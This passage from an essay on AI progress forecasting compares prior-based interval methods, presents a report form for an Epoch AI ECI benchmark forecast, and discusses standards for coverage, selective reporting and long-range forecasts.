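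The prior affects only the interval's length. Many rules have 95 percent coverage, but this one gives the shortest intervals on average if true values follow the prior. For each θ, it accepts the estimates that are most probable under θ relative to their probability under the prior and model as a whole. This excludes θ from the interval as often as possible when another value is true. For a prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a standard error σ, the centre 2θ − 7 becomes θ + (σ²/τ²)(θ − μ).

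In 2018, Chaoyu Yu and Peter Hoff extended this idea to data from many groups, such as households in different counties. They estimate each group's prior from the other groups' data. Because that prior does not depend on the group's own data, each group's interval keeps its exact coverage.

The following table compares the methods for the doubling-time example. All figures are for 95 percent intervals, in months, and a standard error of 1 month:

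| Method | Coverage if the truth is 7 | Coverage if the truth is 4 | Interval if the estimate is 7 | Interval if the estimate is 4 | Interval if the estimate is 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's prior | 99 percent | 41 percent | 5.6 to 8.4 | 4.1 to 6.9 | 8.6 to 11.4 |
| Power prior (one half) | 98 percent | 82 percent | 5.4 to 8.6 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 9.4 to 12.6 |
| Mixture, 20 percent vague | 99 percent | 82 percent | 5.6 to 8.4 | 2.7 to 6.8 | 10.8 to 14.7 |
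| Pratt's interval | 95 percent | 95 percent | 5.4 to 8.6 | 2.4 to 6.6 | 8.5 to 14.6 |
| No prior | 95 percent | 95 percent | 5.0 to 9.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 11.0 to 15.0 |

The power prior and the mixture have the same coverage when the true value is 4 months, but the mixture gives a shorter interval when the expert was right. The mixture's coverage is close to its lowest at 4 months and recovers when the expert was very wrong, whereas the power prior's coverage keeps falling as the true value moves further from 7 months.

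Pratt's interval also has drawbacks. It is on average 12 percent shorter than the interval without a prior if true doubling times follow the expert's prior, but about 8 percent longer if the true doubling time is 4 months. After a very surprising estimate, it extends back towards the prior, and for an estimate of 13 months it is more than 50 percent longer than the interval without a prior. The 95 percent also describes only how often the interval would contain the true doubling time over repeated estimates. For an estimate of 5 months, someone who believes the expert's prior would assign a probability of 92 percent to the true doubling time being in Pratt's interval.

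The more serious limitation is that a 95 percent interval of this kind can be at most 16 percent shorter than the one without a prior, however good the prior is. If the standard error is 3 months, the expert's credible interval is 3.7 months wide, but Pratt's is at least 9.9. Exact coverage therefore requires giving up most of what the expert knows when data are scarce. It also depends on a correct model of the data and on fixing the prior before seeing the estimate.

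Other constructions limit the harm done by a wrong prior guess. *A comparison of Bayesian and frequentist interval estimators in regression* (Kabaila and Dharmarathne, 2014) examines one for an analyst who wants to estimate one quantity in a regression and suspects that another is zero. For example, an AI forecaster might want to estimate the current growth rate and suspect that the rate is not changing. The interval is much shorter on average than the standard one if the suspicion is right, and becomes the standard interval when the data strongly contradict it. For some true values in between, it must be longer than the standard interval, because an interval with guaranteed coverage cannot be shorter than the standard one for some values without being longer for others.

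Kabaila and Dharmarathne compare it with credible intervals from a prior that puts extra probability on exactly zero. The two kinds of interval respond very differently to the data. With that prior, the posterior can have two peaks, one for the case where the suspicion is right and one for the case where it is wrong, and the region of highest posterior probability can split into two ranges. A forecaster who reported a single range would hide the fact that there are two.

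The mixture is usually the better compromise for an elicited prior about AI. It uses more of the expert's knowledge than Pratt's interval when the data agree with the expert, and it gives most of its protection when they disagree. The forecaster should also publish an interval computed without a prior next to the mixture interval, for readers who distrust the expert.

### A report form

The form below combines these requirements and shows what an analyst could have reported on 1 September 2026 for the straight-line ECI forecast discussed earlier. With flat priors on the line's level and slope and on the logarithm of the scatter, the Bayesian prediction interval is the same as the usual regression interval.

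| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Target | ECI score of the next system to set a record, if released on 1 January 2027 |
| Data version | Epoch AI's 13 record scores since September 2024, as they stood on 1 September 2026 |
| Forecast | 170.0, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 167.3 to 172.6 |
| Priors for the level, slope and scatter | Flat; no expert judgement |
| Prior for a change in the slope | Fixed at zero; the analyst's judgement |
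| Known omissions | Errors in the scores; Epoch AI's interval, which includes them, is 166.2 to 176.4 |
| Coverage about six weeks ahead | 7 of 8 in a backtest, compatible with true coverage from 47 to 99.7 percent if the forecasts are independent |
| Coverage four months ahead | Not tested |
| Direction of errors | One miss, above the interval; four scores above the central forecast, two below, two equal to it |
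| Average interval score | 5.8, of which 5.7 is width |
| Hindsight in the backtest | Revised scores; starting date chosen after Epoch AI found that progress had sped up |
| Result under other priors | About half a point lower if an expert expects 10 points a year, give or take 2; about 0.1 points higher if the slope itself rises by 2 points a year from now on |
| Claims that cannot be tested yet | The same line rises another 71 points by about September 2031. No coverage test is possible at this range. If the slope rises by 2 points a year, the date is about August 2030 |

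The row on changes in the slope is easy to overlook, because a forecaster who draws a straight line may not think of it as a prior. But a straight line fixes the change in slope at zero, which is the strongest possible prior. This assumption barely affects the forecast for January, but it moves the five-year date by more than a year. Separating the January forecast from the five-year date lets a reader trust the first without having to accept the second.

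Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174, in November, so any system that sets a record in January must score above 172.6, the upper limit of this forecast's interval, unless Epoch AI revises the scale. Readers could not have predicted this from the form, but it gave three warnings that a report of only the forecast and its interval would have omitted: nobody had tested the method four months ahead, the analyst had left out a known source of error, and scores had tended to exceed the central forecast.

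For an elicited prior, the report should also state how many experts took part, the exact wording of the question, which data the experts had already seen, how the analyst combined their answers, and how well the experts' earlier intervals had performed. The FDA draft includes a useful recommendation for priors built from data, which is that companies describe the sources they left out and explain why. A forecaster who bases a growth rate on METR's time horizons and ignores the ECI could explain that choice in a sentence.

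The form should also fit on a page or two, because few AI forecasters have a drug company's statistics department, and even drug companies had difficulty with the FDA's much longer list. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* reports that the trade group PhRMA asked for visual aids and workshops because of the draft's "complexity and technical nature".

### Would forecasters pad their intervals?

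The form includes the interval score because forecasters could raise their hit rate by giving very wide intervals. In the ECI backtest, doubling the width of every interval would have raised the number of hits from seven to eight out of eight, but nearly doubled the average score, from 5.8 to 11.3 (lower is better). Halving every width would have raised the average score to about 8. Forecasters can still pad an interval for a date decades away, since there is no outcome to score. Readers can, however, compare its width with those of other forecasters' intervals and ask what evidence would have made it narrower.

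In the self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Kacper Saks (2026), an engineer who builds trading systems, argues that published AI timelines are too confident because forecasters try many models and report one. Saks wants them to report a "deflated" forecast, with the interval widened by a calculated amount. The calculation adapts a correction that investors apply to trading strategies chosen from many candidates. Saks predicted that it would widen the interval of one well-known forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the factor was 1.285.

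Reporting this failure was commendable, but the test checked only the size of the correction, not whether the wider intervals contained the outcome more often. If errors follow a bell curve, a factor of 1.285 would restore 95 percent coverage only if the original intervals had 87 percent coverage, and we cannot tell from either number whether they did. Saks acknowledges that the financial formula assumes independent data from an unchanging process, which AI progress is not, and that forecasters rarely disclose how many models they tried. A simpler remedy than a formula would be for forecasters to list the models they tried and show the forecasts from those that fitted about equally well.

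### Are there enough outcomes?

Eight forecasts are too few to support a pass mark. Suppose a journal or regulator required 90 percent intervals to contain the outcome at least 85 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with eight independent forecasts would still fail 19 percent of the time. Outcomes in AI are normally correlated, which would make a single bad year even more damaging.

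For now, the standard should require forecasters to report coverage but should not set a minimum. A short record is still useful if its uncertainty is reported next to it. From the seven hits out of eight on the form, a reader can see that the method has not failed badly, but also that there is little evidence it works. Requiring publication also gets forecasters to start keeping records early. Those who wait for a large sample will lose the early outcomes or have to reconstruct them with hindsight.

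Pooling forecasts from many people would add some information, but less than the number of forecasts suggests, because fifty forecasts of the same ECI score are all tested against one outcome. A common reporting format would help more by letting analysts combine forecasts of different targets over many years. They can do this only if each record gives the target, the data version and the date on which the forecaster committed to the interval.

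### What about the forecasts nobody reports?

If a forecaster makes 20 forecasts with 90 percent intervals and 14 of the intervals contain the outcome, quietly dropping three of the six misses raises the hit rate from 70 to 82 percent. Readers can't detect the omission from any statistic calculated on the remaining 17. The Forecast Hub dealt with this problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes were known, and AI forecasters could deposit theirs with a third party that records the date.

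A standard should also require forecasters to score each interval on its original date, even if they have since revised it. Otherwise, they could replace every interval that was about to miss. Ajeya Cotra, for example, abandoned her January 2026 forecast of time horizons within two months. Her new view was better informed, but the original interval should still count. Forecasters may reasonably withdraw a question that has become meaningless, such as when the benchmark no longer exists, but they should record the withdrawal and the reason for it.

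Selection can also bias the prior. In its device guidance, the FDA warns that building a prior only from favourable studies creates bias, and it asks companies to include unfavourable ones too. An AI forecaster who elicits a prior from colleagues with similar views has the same problem, even if every resulting forecast goes into the record. If forecasters name the experts, or at least say how they chose them, readers can judge how one-sided the panel was.

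### Would the standard discourage long-range forecasts?

Forecasters who can show good coverage for next quarter's scores might look more credible than those who forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Some forecasters might then avoid the harder question, or answer it in words too vague to score. That would be a loss, because governments and companies have to prepare for such events whether or not anyone can calibrate the forecasts.

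The form reduces this risk by accepting "no coverage test is possible" as an ordinary entry, without counting it as a failure. The FDA's draft similarly allows a company with a well-supported prior to be judged by different measures. In both cases, the exemption should require extra work. A long-range forecaster would have to report the forecast date under other priors, identify the judgement that affects it most, and derive from the same model at least one prediction that will resolve within a year or two.

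The last requirement is the hardest to enforce, because a forecaster can choose an easy prediction that has little to do with the long-range claim. A better choice is one for which rival models give different answers. If one forecaster expects AI research to speed itself up and another expects a steady trend, both can publish intervals for the same measure of research speed at the end of 2027. The outcome can count against the mechanism behind one forecaster's date for human-level AI years before that date arrives, though it will not show whose date is right.
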